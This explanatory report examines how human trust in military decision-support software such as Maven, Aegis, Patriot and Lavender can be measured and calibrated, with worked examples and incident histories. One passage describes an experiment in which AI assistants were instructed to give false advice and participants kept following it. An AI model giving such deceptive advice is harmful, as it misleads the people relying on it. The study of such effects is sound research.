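# Calibrating Human Trust in Military Decision-Support Algorithms

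## What does it mean for trust in a military algorithm to be calibrated?

A military decision-support system is software that gives a person information, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use such systems to find targets in imagery, match weapons to targets and summarise intelligence. The output is sometimes wrong, and users often have no time to check it fully, so they act partly on a belief about how good the software is. Trust is calibrated when this belief is accurate. A user who thinks a system is right nine times in ten has calibrated trust if that is the true rate, and trusts the system too much if the true rate is seven in ten.

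### From sensor data to a decision

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed and the US government owns. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the work of such systems into six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface.

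In outline, a targeting task begins with Maven taking in data feeds and linking data about the same object or place. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, citing the trade outlet DefenseScoop, reports that this step includes computer vision that detects objects in drone video. Maven then uses the linked data to generate information for a particular user. An officer directing a corps's artillery, for instance, might get a list of likely threats, with a priority for each and the friendly units best able to engage them. The officer reads this on a customizable display and accepts or rejects it. If the officer approves, Maven sends the target information and the fire order to the artillery unit through the Army's existing fire-control software, so nobody has to retype them.

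An error can enter at any of these steps. The vision algorithm may mistake a bus for a missile launcher, or the software may combine two reports about different vehicles. The officer sees only the finished recommendation. Transmitting data automatically prevents copying errors, but it also removes people who might have noticed something odd while copying.

The approval matters more as fewer people handle more targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) cites a Pentagon official who says that more than 100,000 personnel now use Maven. Terrill reports that defense officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury. That averages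 about one target every three minutes, though the figure does not show how many people reviewed the targets or how long each review took.

### Belief, trust and behaviour

Actual effectiveness is how often a system's output is right for a stated task under stated conditions. Perceived effectiveness is how often the user believes it is right for that task under those conditions. The conditions must be stated because performance varies with the setting. CSET warns commanders that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A detector that finds tanks in a desert may have a different success rate in a forest, so a user who judges its effectiveness accurately in the desert can badly misjudge it in the forest.

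Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is that behaviour, meaning what the user does with the output.

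People's use of a machine can differ from their trust in it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, and that people confident in their own skill tend to prefer manual control. In *Trusting machine intelligence*, a study from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Mayer (2023) notes that people forced to act quickly may not critically examine the machine's output. An officer under such pressure could accept a recommendation while doubting it.

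Users over-trust an algorithm when they think it is more effective than it is, and under-trust it when they think it is less effective than it is. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, and found that researchers often confuse it with appropriate reliance. Some authors use "overtrust" to mean relying on a wrong output, whatever the user believed at the time.

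Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automation, and it takes two forms. In errors of commission, the user follows wrong advice. Mayer describes a study in which pilots who received a computer's de-icing recommendations outperformed pilots without the aid when the advice was correct, but did worse when it was incorrect. In errors of omission, the user fails to act because no alert came, as when an air-defence operator ignores a radar track that the software has not flagged. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is the better guide. Mayer describes a similar pattern in which operators start with high expectations, see an error, and then trust the system less than it deserves.

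### The four outcomes of a recommendation

Suppose a system issues 100 recommendations and 90 of them are right. (This figure is illustrative, not an estimate of Maven's accuracy.) The user can follow or reject each one, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows the results for four users, with averages for the two who choose at random. The last user recognises six of the ten errors but also rejects four correct recommendations.

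| User | Correct advice followed | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Accepts half at random | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Accepts 90 at random | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82 |
| Can tell some errors apart | 86 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 92 |

General scepticism is a poor remedy for over-trust, as the user who accepts half the recommendations at random shows. That user follows five wrong recommendations instead of ten, but also rejects 45 good ones. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that less willingness to rely on a system reduces reliance across the board, whereas users need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on it in a particular case.

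The users in the last two rows both accept 90 recommendations out of 100, which matches the share that is right, and both could truthfully say that they consider the system 90% reliable. Yet one makes 82 good decisions and the other 92. The right average level of trust is therefore not enough, because the user must also distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. Someone who cannot do this would make more good decisions by accepting everything, which yields 90, than by trying to match their acceptance rate to the system's accuracy.

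All this counts a wrong strike and a missed target as equally bad, which few commanders would do. Let one wrong recommendation followed cost as much as *r* correct recommendations rejected. Accepting a recommendation that has probability *p* of being right then makes sense only if

*p* > *r* / (*r* + 1).

The threshold is 50% when *r* = 1 and 90% when *r* = 9. If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold rises to about 95%, and a perfectly calibrated user who cannot tell this system's correct outputs from its wrong ones should reject them all. The loss is 90 units for a user who rejects everything, 200 for one who accepts everything, and 84 for one who spots some errors. On these numbers, the system is worth having only for a user who can spot errors, and it reduces that user's loss by only 6 units compared with rejecting everything.

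The table does not show what users believe. The user who accepts every recommendation may think the system is infallible, may know that it is right 90% of the time but have no way to find the errors, or may think it is poor but have no time to question its recommendations. Measuring trust therefore requires measuring belief and behaviour separately. The table also leaves out errors of omission, because a threat that the software never flagged is not among the 100 recommendations.

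### Misuse, disuse and the three properties of appropriate trust

Mehrotra and colleagues trace the idea of calibrating trust in machines to Bonnie Muir's 1987 model of how users come to trust decision aids, which dates from a time when researchers worried about operators in nuclear power plants. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its standard terms for what goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it, which encourages both misuse and disuse. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 US Army Research Laboratory report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, starts from the finding that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

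Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and explain that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare its target is. If 10 of 10,000 vehicles are missile launchers, a detector that finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles will flag 9 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so only about 8% of its alerts will be correct. An operator who ignores most of these alerts may be judging their reliability accurately, but may still miss a launcher. The difference between the 90% and 8% figures is another reason to name the task before quoting a figure for the detector's effectiveness.

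Lee and See treated misuse and disuse as problems of how well a person's trust fits the machine, and they described that fit using three properties. One of these is calibration, which they define as how closely a person's trust matches the automation's capabilities.

Resolution is how precisely trust separates different levels of capability. Suppose that 50 of the 100 recommendations above are made in clear weather, where 49 are right, and the other 50 in dust, where 41 are right. A user who expects 90% to be right in both conditions is calibrated overall but has no resolution. A user who knows the difference can concentrate on the 50 recommendations made in dust, which include nine of the ten errors, but still needs independent evidence, such as the raw video, to identify those errors.

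Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Lee and See call the part-by-part kind functional specificity. Ordinary operators appear capable of it. In experiments Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. It is less clear whether this carries over to a system like Maven, which the Pentagon's AI chief says has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). When many algorithms feed one product, a user who sees a bad result may struggle to tell which of them deserves less trust.

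Temporal specificity is the extent to which trust follows changes in a system's capability from moment to moment. The XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, in a test that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say "did not go especially well", but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. An officer who still held the view they formed in 2020 would have been judging the system by an outdated version. Lee and See report that low initial reliability keeps trust and reliance down even after the automation improves, possibly because people don't use a system they distrust and so never see it work. Trust can also stay too high, such as when an enemy changes its camouflage overnight and last month's success rate no longer applies.

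### Two ways to close the gap

If perceived and actual effectiveness differ, one can change the belief or change the system to make the belief accurate. Lee and See separate these aims by distinguishing trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, which lets users form well-calibrated trust with high resolution and specificity. Trustable automation might, for instance, show users its past performance, how that performance varied with the situation, and intermediate results they can understand. Lee and See first advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, "not greater trust".

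The best-performing algorithm may be so complex that nobody can tell when it is about to fail. Lee and See think a human and an algorithm could sometimes perform better together if the algorithm were simpler and less capable. They leave open how often this happens and how much displays and training can reduce the trade-off between capability and predictability.

Improving the system also changes what people believe about it and how closely they watch it. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had several tasks and a highly reliable automated aid were poor at noticing its failures, while people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost all of them. Suppose engineers raise the system's accuracy from 90% to 95%, and the user in the earlier example, who caught six errors in ten, now accepts everything without checking. Good decisions rise from 92 to 95, but the number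 of wrong recommendations the user follows also rises, from four to five. By the rule above for weighing errors, the upgrade makes matters worse if a wrong strike is more than four times as bad as a missed target.

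## How are actual and perceived effectiveness measured?

Finding the gap between actual and perceived effectiveness requires measuring how often a system is right and how often its user thinks it is right, for the same task under the same conditions. Measuring the system's true hit rate is at least as hard as finding out what the user believes, although it looks like a routine job for engineers with a test range.

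### One accuracy figure can mislead

Suppose a drone films 1,000 objects, of which 50 are hostile. The detection software flags 90% of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Averaged over many such flights, the results look like this:

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 47.5 | 92.5 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 902.5 | 907.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

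A salesman could truthfully say that the software finds 90% of hostile objects, or that it sorts about 95% of all objects correctly, but only about 49% of its flags are right (45 out of 92.5). An officer deciding whether to fire on a flagged object needs the 49% figure, while one deciding whether a road without flags is safe needs to know that about 0.6% of unflagged objects are hostile. The 95% figure helps neither officer, since software that never flagged anything would also sort 95% of the objects correctly.

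More generally, if *b* is the share of objects that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile objects that the software flags, and *f* the share of other objects that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With the same software, the share of flags that are correct is 95% if half the objects are hostile, but 8% if only 5 in 1,000 are. A test range with equal numbers of hostile and harmless vehicles would therefore give a figure of about 95%, even though most of the software's flags are wrong on the drone's actual flights.

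### Why test results may not hold in the field

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate, treated as fixed so far, can both change once the software leaves the test range. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an advocacy group, contrasts machine-learning systems with the older air-defence systems Aegis and Patriot, which run on if-then rules. The older systems have produced tragic accidents, but engineers could trace afterwards why an input led to an output. A machine-learning system is trained rather than programmed, so testers have to measure its detection rate by running it on examples, and they learn the rate only for the conditions they test.

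An enemy will look for conditions that the testers did not try. In *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, a set of Pentagon slides, Sablon (2025) expects all combatants to rely more on decoys, and spoofing and deception to be the norm. If the enemy in the example puts out 50 decoys and the software flags half of them, the officer sees 25 more false flags, and the share of flags that are right drops from 49% to 38%. The share will fall further if the enemy learns which decoys work best, and tests run before the decoys appeared could not have revealed this.

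A test result can also go out of date. A vision algorithm may locate a launcher correctly on Monday, but that location will be wrong by Thursday if the launcher has moved. A software update may fix one weakness and introduce another, so earlier test figures describe a version no longer in use. Sablon's slides call for adversarial testing throughout a system's life, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* makes the case for benchmarking defence AI continuously. This takes a lot of work, since testing four updates a year on five types of terrain requires at least 20 rounds.

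Records from real operations can be used to measure an algorithm's actual effectiveness only if someone finds out which recommendations were right. This is easy in a simulator. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator and told them after each decision whether they had correctly identified a target or a decoy. It is harder in a war, where a strike may destroy the evidence, the site may lie behind enemy lines, and news of a mistake may take months to arrive.

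The known outcomes are also a biased sample, because units have more reason to follow up the recommendations they acted on. Suppose an officer approves 50 of the 92.5 flags in the example and 40 of those turn out to be right. The unit will record a hit rate of 80% for software whose flags are right 49% of the time. The 80% measures the officer and the software together, so a less careful officer who takes it as the software's own hit rate will over-trust the software.

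### When nobody can check the answer

Some military questions have an answer that nobody learns, such as whether a burnt-out vehicle had been a launcher. Others have no clear answer. For example, if a planning tool advises a commander to hold a bridge and the commander does so, nobody will see what would have happened if the commander had withdrawn.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers should calibrate trust only for "small-world" problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known and someone can judge which outputs are correct. In "large-world" problems, people may be unsure what their options are or even what they want. They give the example of a hiker who asks a tool which of two paths to take before a storm. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, which has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the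 rain and is hurt. The hiker's trust in the tool was accurate, but we can't judge from that whether taking its advice was a good decision.

A framework by Guo and colleagues uses statistical decision theory to measure reliance against an ideal decision-maker. Benk and Sokol object that it works only after somebody has settled the options and the value of each outcome. Their objection seems right for a tool that compares campaign plans. It has much less force for a detector, because whether an object is a launcher has a definite answer even when the evidence is missing.

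Language models make the problem more common, since people ask them for advice on all sorts of questions with no answer key. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose checking whether a recommendation survives changes to the question. Imagine a model that recommends the northern route for a supply convoy over the southern one. Their procedure runs four kinds of test:

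- It asks the same question repeatedly, to see whether the model keeps recommending the northern route.
- It makes changes that should not matter, such as listing the southern route first.
- It makes the question more specific, for instance by saying that the convoy will travel at night.
- It moves to a broader or related question, such as which route to use for all traffic that month.

A recommendation that changes in either of the first two tests has "no warrant". If it changes only when the question becomes more specific, it has "conditional" warrant, and the officer should supply more detail before relying on it. A recommendation that passes these tests has "basic" warrant if it changes when the question becomes broader and "strong" warrant if it does not.

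Vardi and Sedoc tested this procedure on several families of language models. In one comparison, experts sorted recommendations into the four grades beforehand. For all six models, the procedure's average grade rose or stayed level as the experts' grade rose, and the upward trend was statistically significant for five. Higher grades also went with more agreement among people who judged the same choices independently. This was true of all seven models in that comparison and statistically significant for six.

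A stable recommendation can still be wrong. A model using an old map might send the convoy over a destroyed bridge no matter how the officer words the question, and people using the same map might agree. The tests are therefore better at catching unreliable advice than at confirming that advice is reliable.

### Asking users what they believe

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. After each simulated mission, Scielzo and Lin had participants rate the aircraft on a 12-item scale, scoring qualities such as dependability and predictability from 0 to 100. They also put a five-point trust rating on the cockpit tablet, which blinked if 45 seconds passed without an answer.

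One way to test such a scale is to vary the system's quality and see whether the scores change with it. In this study they did, with live ratings averaging 3.8 in missions where the system's recommendations were good or started out good, and 2.4 in the others.

A trust score of 3.8 out of 5 does not estimate how often a system is right, so it cannot show whether trust is too high for a system that is right 80% of the time. The scale can show that trust rose or fell, but not whether it changed by the right amount.

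A more direct method is to ask for a number, such as "Of the next 100 flags in this terrain, how many will be right?" Some evidence suggests that people answer this kind of question better than they fill in a rating scale. In one of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants took advice from other humans. Their estimates of how often each advisor had erred correlated with the advisors' records, but their ratings of the advisors' reliability did not. The same comparison would be worth making with software.

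With both numbers in hand, the gap is a subtraction:

gap = perceived hit rate − actual hit rate.

A positive gap means over-trust and a negative gap means under-trust. In the drone example, an officer who is told, accurately, that the software "finds 90% of targets" might conclude that 90% of its flags are right. The gap is then 90 − 49 = 41 percentage points, entirely because the officer confused the share of targets found with the share of flags that are right.

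If half of a unit's officers overestimate an algorithm's hit rate by 20 percentage points and the other half underestimate it by 20, the average error is zero even though every officer is wrong. Averaging the absolute errors prevents them from cancelling out.

Researchers can also ask users to estimate the probability that each recommendation is right, then check whether, for example, about 80% of the recommendations rated at 80% were right. Weather forecasters have long assessed their forecasts this way. Formal calibration analysis of this kind is apparently rare in research on AI advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found none that used it.

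### How little ten uses can teach

Users might be expected to correct their own beliefs through experience. The trouble is that a good system makes few errors to learn from. If a system is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no error in ten uses is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

If 100 officers each use this system ten times, on average about 35 will see no errors. About seven will see three or more, which suggests a hit rate of 70% or worse. The officers may then disagree about how reliable the system is, even though each reports their own experience honestly.

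An officer would need 29 uses before the chance of a perfect record fell below 5%. A perfect record in ten uses is weak evidence of accuracy, because a system that is right only 74% of the time has a 5% chance of producing one. These figures assume that the officer learns whether each recommendation was right, which often doesn't happen in war. Pooling the 100 officers' records would give 1,000 uses and an estimate within about two percentage points of the truth, if the errors are independent. If most of the errors came in one dusty week, the estimate would be less precise than it looks.

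### Watching what users do

Reliance is easier to observe than belief, because software can log which recommendations a user accepts. But a single acceptance rate mixes good decisions with bad ones. Two rates separate them:

reliance on correct advice = correct recommendations followed / all correct recommendations

rejection of wrong advice = wrong recommendations rejected / all wrong recommendations

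Ideally, a user would accept 100% of the right recommendations and reject 100% of the wrong ones. In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, the user who accepts everything scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. The user who accepts 90 at random scores 90% and 10%, and the user who can spot some errors scores 96% and 60%. Anyone who accepts recommendations at random will average a total of 100%, whatever share they accept, so the amount above 100% measures how well a user tells right advice from wrong. For the user who can spot some errors, it is about 56 percentage points.

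These rates count users as having followed the software even if they would have chosen the same target without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that agreement between a person and an AI may only mean that both reached the same answer. Experimenters can address this by asking for a decision both before and after showing the advice. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) used this design and found that in each condition, 38–44% of participants switched from approval to rejection after talking to an AI. Switching shows that the conversation had an influence, but judging whether the influence was good also requires knowing which answer was right.

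Studies define reliance differently. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) lists several measures. Some researchers look only at how often people follow incorrect advice, others at the accuracy of the final decision. Schemmer and colleagues use a two-dimensional measure that also covers whether people were right to rely on themselves. If a study counts only how often people follow incorrect advice, someone who rejects all advice would get a perfect score. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same training course or display even if both are done correctly.

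### Stated trust and reliance can move apart

People's stated trust is only loosely related to their behaviour, so measuring one is not enough. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed an AI's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, and only about 7% of the variation in how often they used the AI's explanations.

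The choice of trust measure matters too. In Scielzo and Lin's simulator, the questionnaire participants completed after each mission correlated with how often they had complied with recommendations (0.48). The live ratings had varied clearly with the quality of the recommendations, but they had no significant relationship with compliance. The study was small, and CAE, which sells military training simulators, funded it, but the result is a reason not to assume that live trust ratings predict what a pilot will do.

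*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports experiments with AI models that had been instructed to make false claims. In one experiment, participants rated the unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials, even though they had received feedback. Ratings and behaviour agreed in most comparisons. Where they disagreed, ratings usually reflected the quality of the advice better than behaviour did, so these participants often seem to have noticed a problem without acting on it.

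Errors may also change people's reported trust more than their reliance. Fike and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants' trust ratings fell after they saw an AI make mistakes, but their reliance fell by less. This was the only one of the six reviewed studies that deliberately introduced AI errors, so the pattern needs more support. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a similar result from a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, in which information about an expert system improved users' judgement of its reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice.

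Following advice one doesn't trust can be sensible. A user who thinks the software is right 60% of the time should follow it if their own guess would be right only half the time. People may also follow advice they doubt because it is convenient. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted the AI's competence, citing its made-up facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily because it had social advantages over asking a human expert. An officer on night duty may likewise prefer a doubtful answer from the software to waking a specialist. Neither reason justifies the choice of participants who followed the unhelpful assistant, since its advice was bad and the feedback allowed them to find that out.

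*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* concludes that researchers should treat reliance as a behaviour, separate from trust, and judge it by whether people follow correct advice. Benk and Sokol add that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by counting how many AI predictions people accept, even though the concepts differ. The difference between trust and reliance matters to a commander whose officers approve too many bad recommendations. Showing the officers the software's record might help if they over-trust it, but not if they already know the record and have only 30 seconds per target.

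### The Pentagon's centre for measuring calibrated trust

The US Defense Department's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to work on these problems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI* described it as a pilot that would bring in partners from inside and outside the department. The university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* explained that the center was needed because there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI.

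An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey set out to measure soldiers' trust in AI-enabled weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, starting with a tabletop wargame and moving on to drone demonstrations, a virtual battlefield, field exercises with simulated munitions, and live fire. The equipment included armed drones and four-legged robots carrying weapons. At one event the soldiers also used AI mission-planning software, which is closer to decision support.

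Mezzacappa and colleagues wanted a new questionnaire because existing ones had mostly been validated on civilians, or on young military personnel with little experience of soldiers' operations. Theirs asked soldiers to choose between an AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding fratricide. They then ran a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. One group concerned whether the device followed the mission plan and worked properly, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because it consisted of positive questions about trust that counted negatively. The researchers concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed confusing questions.

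Researchers also embedded with soldiers for a month, from before their training on the new equipment until after the exercises, and used body cameras and microphones to record them planning and fighting. In the virtual battlefield, they measured the soldiers' performance and their reliance on the equipment. At the live-fire event, three groups used drones that performed with different levels of success. This is the right way to test whether trust follows actual effectiveness, but the exercise ended when all three drones broke.

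This is a richer set of methods than most laboratory studies use, and it includes real equipment that fails in unplanned ways. But the published overview does not compare the hit rate soldiers expected with the hit rate the equipment achieved, and that comparison is needed to tell whether their trust was calibrated. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still processing the recordings and wrote that future funding would support a full interpretation of the data.

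It is unclear whether that funding came. The Pentagon slides, posted in June 2025, list CaTE among projects the department was setting up and would expand "as funding allows". *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence* (Military and Aerospace Electronics, 2025) reports that, in the same month, the Air Force announced a five-year, $1.5 billion contract for Carnegie Mellon to run the Software Engineering Institute. The contract secures the institute, which hosts CaTE, but does not necessarily fund CaTE itself.

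The centre's guidance for developers includes an April 2025 guidebook on developing and testing autonomous weapons that use machine learning, according to the secondary notes *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025), published in August 2025, gives advice on preparing training data. It appears to be CaTE's latest public report. The department does not seem to have announced a standard trust measure or the centre's closure.

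## What happened in operations when trust and performance came apart?

Nobody asks operators during a real operation how many of the next 100 outputs will be right, so investigators and journalists have to reconstruct what people believed from testimony, recordings and leaks. They have done this, with varying success, for American air defences in 1988 and 2003, Israel's targeting systems in Gaza, a missile strike on an Iranian school, and a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship.

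Misplaced trust can be blamed for a disaster only if the people involved believed the system was better or worse than it was, and an accurate belief would probably have changed what they did. A wrong output before the disaster does not prove this by itself.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar, computers and missiles. Writers on military AI often cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output.

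The US Navy's own inquiry, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support that claim. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. People had to make that judgement from the contact's position, speed and altitude, which Aegis gave them, and from any reply by its transponder, a radio that answers an electronic query with a code. Military aircraft reply in Mode II and airliners in Mode III, but Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III.

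*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, describes how the crew misidentified the airliner. It took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, while Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's equipment picked up a Mode II reply, most likely from an F-14 fighter parked at the airfield. The operator attributed the reply to the aircraft taking off and reported an F-14. The officer in charge of air defence had a sailor look for the flight in the published timetable, but the sailor missed it, partly because the room was dark and Dubai was in a different time zone.

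The captain, William Rogers, then asked about the contact by its original track number, 4474. The computer had since renumbered the airliner 4131 and given 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. Rogers was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but sounded like a fighter beginning an attack. When he fired, the ship's own radar showed the airliner climbing and sending only the Mode III code.

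Aegis held accurate data that might have shown a calm reader the contact was an airliner, but it never displayed a judgment about the contact's identity for the crew to reject. The crew accepted two genuine readings and attributed them to the wrong aircraft. The design made both mistakes easier, because the operator had to move the equipment's listening range by hand to keep it on the airliner, and the computer reused a track number within minutes. Crowe also recommended that the large display show whether a contact was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays of critical information on approaching targets.

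Crowe doubted that the errors changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide about an aircraft that was heading for his ship and ignoring his warnings. Crowe was not neutral, because he had first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted him on both points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Cox reports that some officers, including captains of nearby ships who had correctly judged the contact to be an airliner, blamed Rogers's aggressiveness. Neither Crowe's explanation nor theirs involves distrust of Aegis.

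The clearest judgement about the quality of Aegis came from Commander David Carlson of another ship, the frigate USS Sides. He saw the contact climbing steadily and detected none of the emissions he would expect from an F-14. He aimed his missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter react, but it did nothing. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner, but did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that Vincennes had a better picture with Aegis. Aegis did have the better radar, but he was wrong to infer that the people using it had reached a better conclusion.

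### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose software classifies radar tracks and can recommend an engagement or carry one out. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss, published in 2004, gives the clearer account of what happened. The software classified the returning jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for an incoming missile, queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The board found that the classification rules were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of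 the threat Iraq posed. The battery also lacked the communications links to compare its picture with other units'. The Army trained crews to react quickly and to trust the system. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic. Automatic operation suited defense against a heavy missile attack, but during the campaign the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

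The board judged at least eight of the nine missile engagements successful. Patriot was thus good at hitting missiles but worse at telling them from aircraft, and its record on the first task could easily raise a crew's confidence in it on the second. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, blamed uncritical trust in the automation. He argued that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then overruling it within seconds, and that the Army had given its crews this job without training them to the level of expertise it required.

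Patriot is a better example of over-trust than Vincennes is of aversion, because the Patriot crew followed a wrong classification. Even so, accurate beliefs about the system's reliability might not have saved the Tornado. A crew that expects to die if the classification is right may sensibly fire even if it thinks the classification is well under 90% likely to be right. If it considers losing its own battery as bad as losing a friendly jet, the rule given earlier puts the threshold at 50%, but nobody recorded what probability the Patriot crew had in mind.

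### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military used two decision-support systems in the Gaza war that began in 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender identifies people it links to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The best-known account of Lavender is a 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, which relied on unnamed intelligence officers. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the investigation as finding that personnel in the war's early days often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

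The Israeli military disputed this. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal criteria. In a footnote citing a later Washington Post report by Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues also call the claim that reviews lasted seconds "likely incorrect" and say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted.

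These accounts point to different faults. If reviewers approved names quickly because they thought the software almost never erred, they over-trusted it. If commanders knew that about one name in ten was wrong and approved the names anyway, their trust was calibrated, and the objection is to how they weighed a mistake. By the earlier rule, accepting every output of a system that is right 90% of the time makes sense only to someone who considers a wrong killing less than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. Correcting that person's beliefs about the software, through a display or training, would not change their decision.

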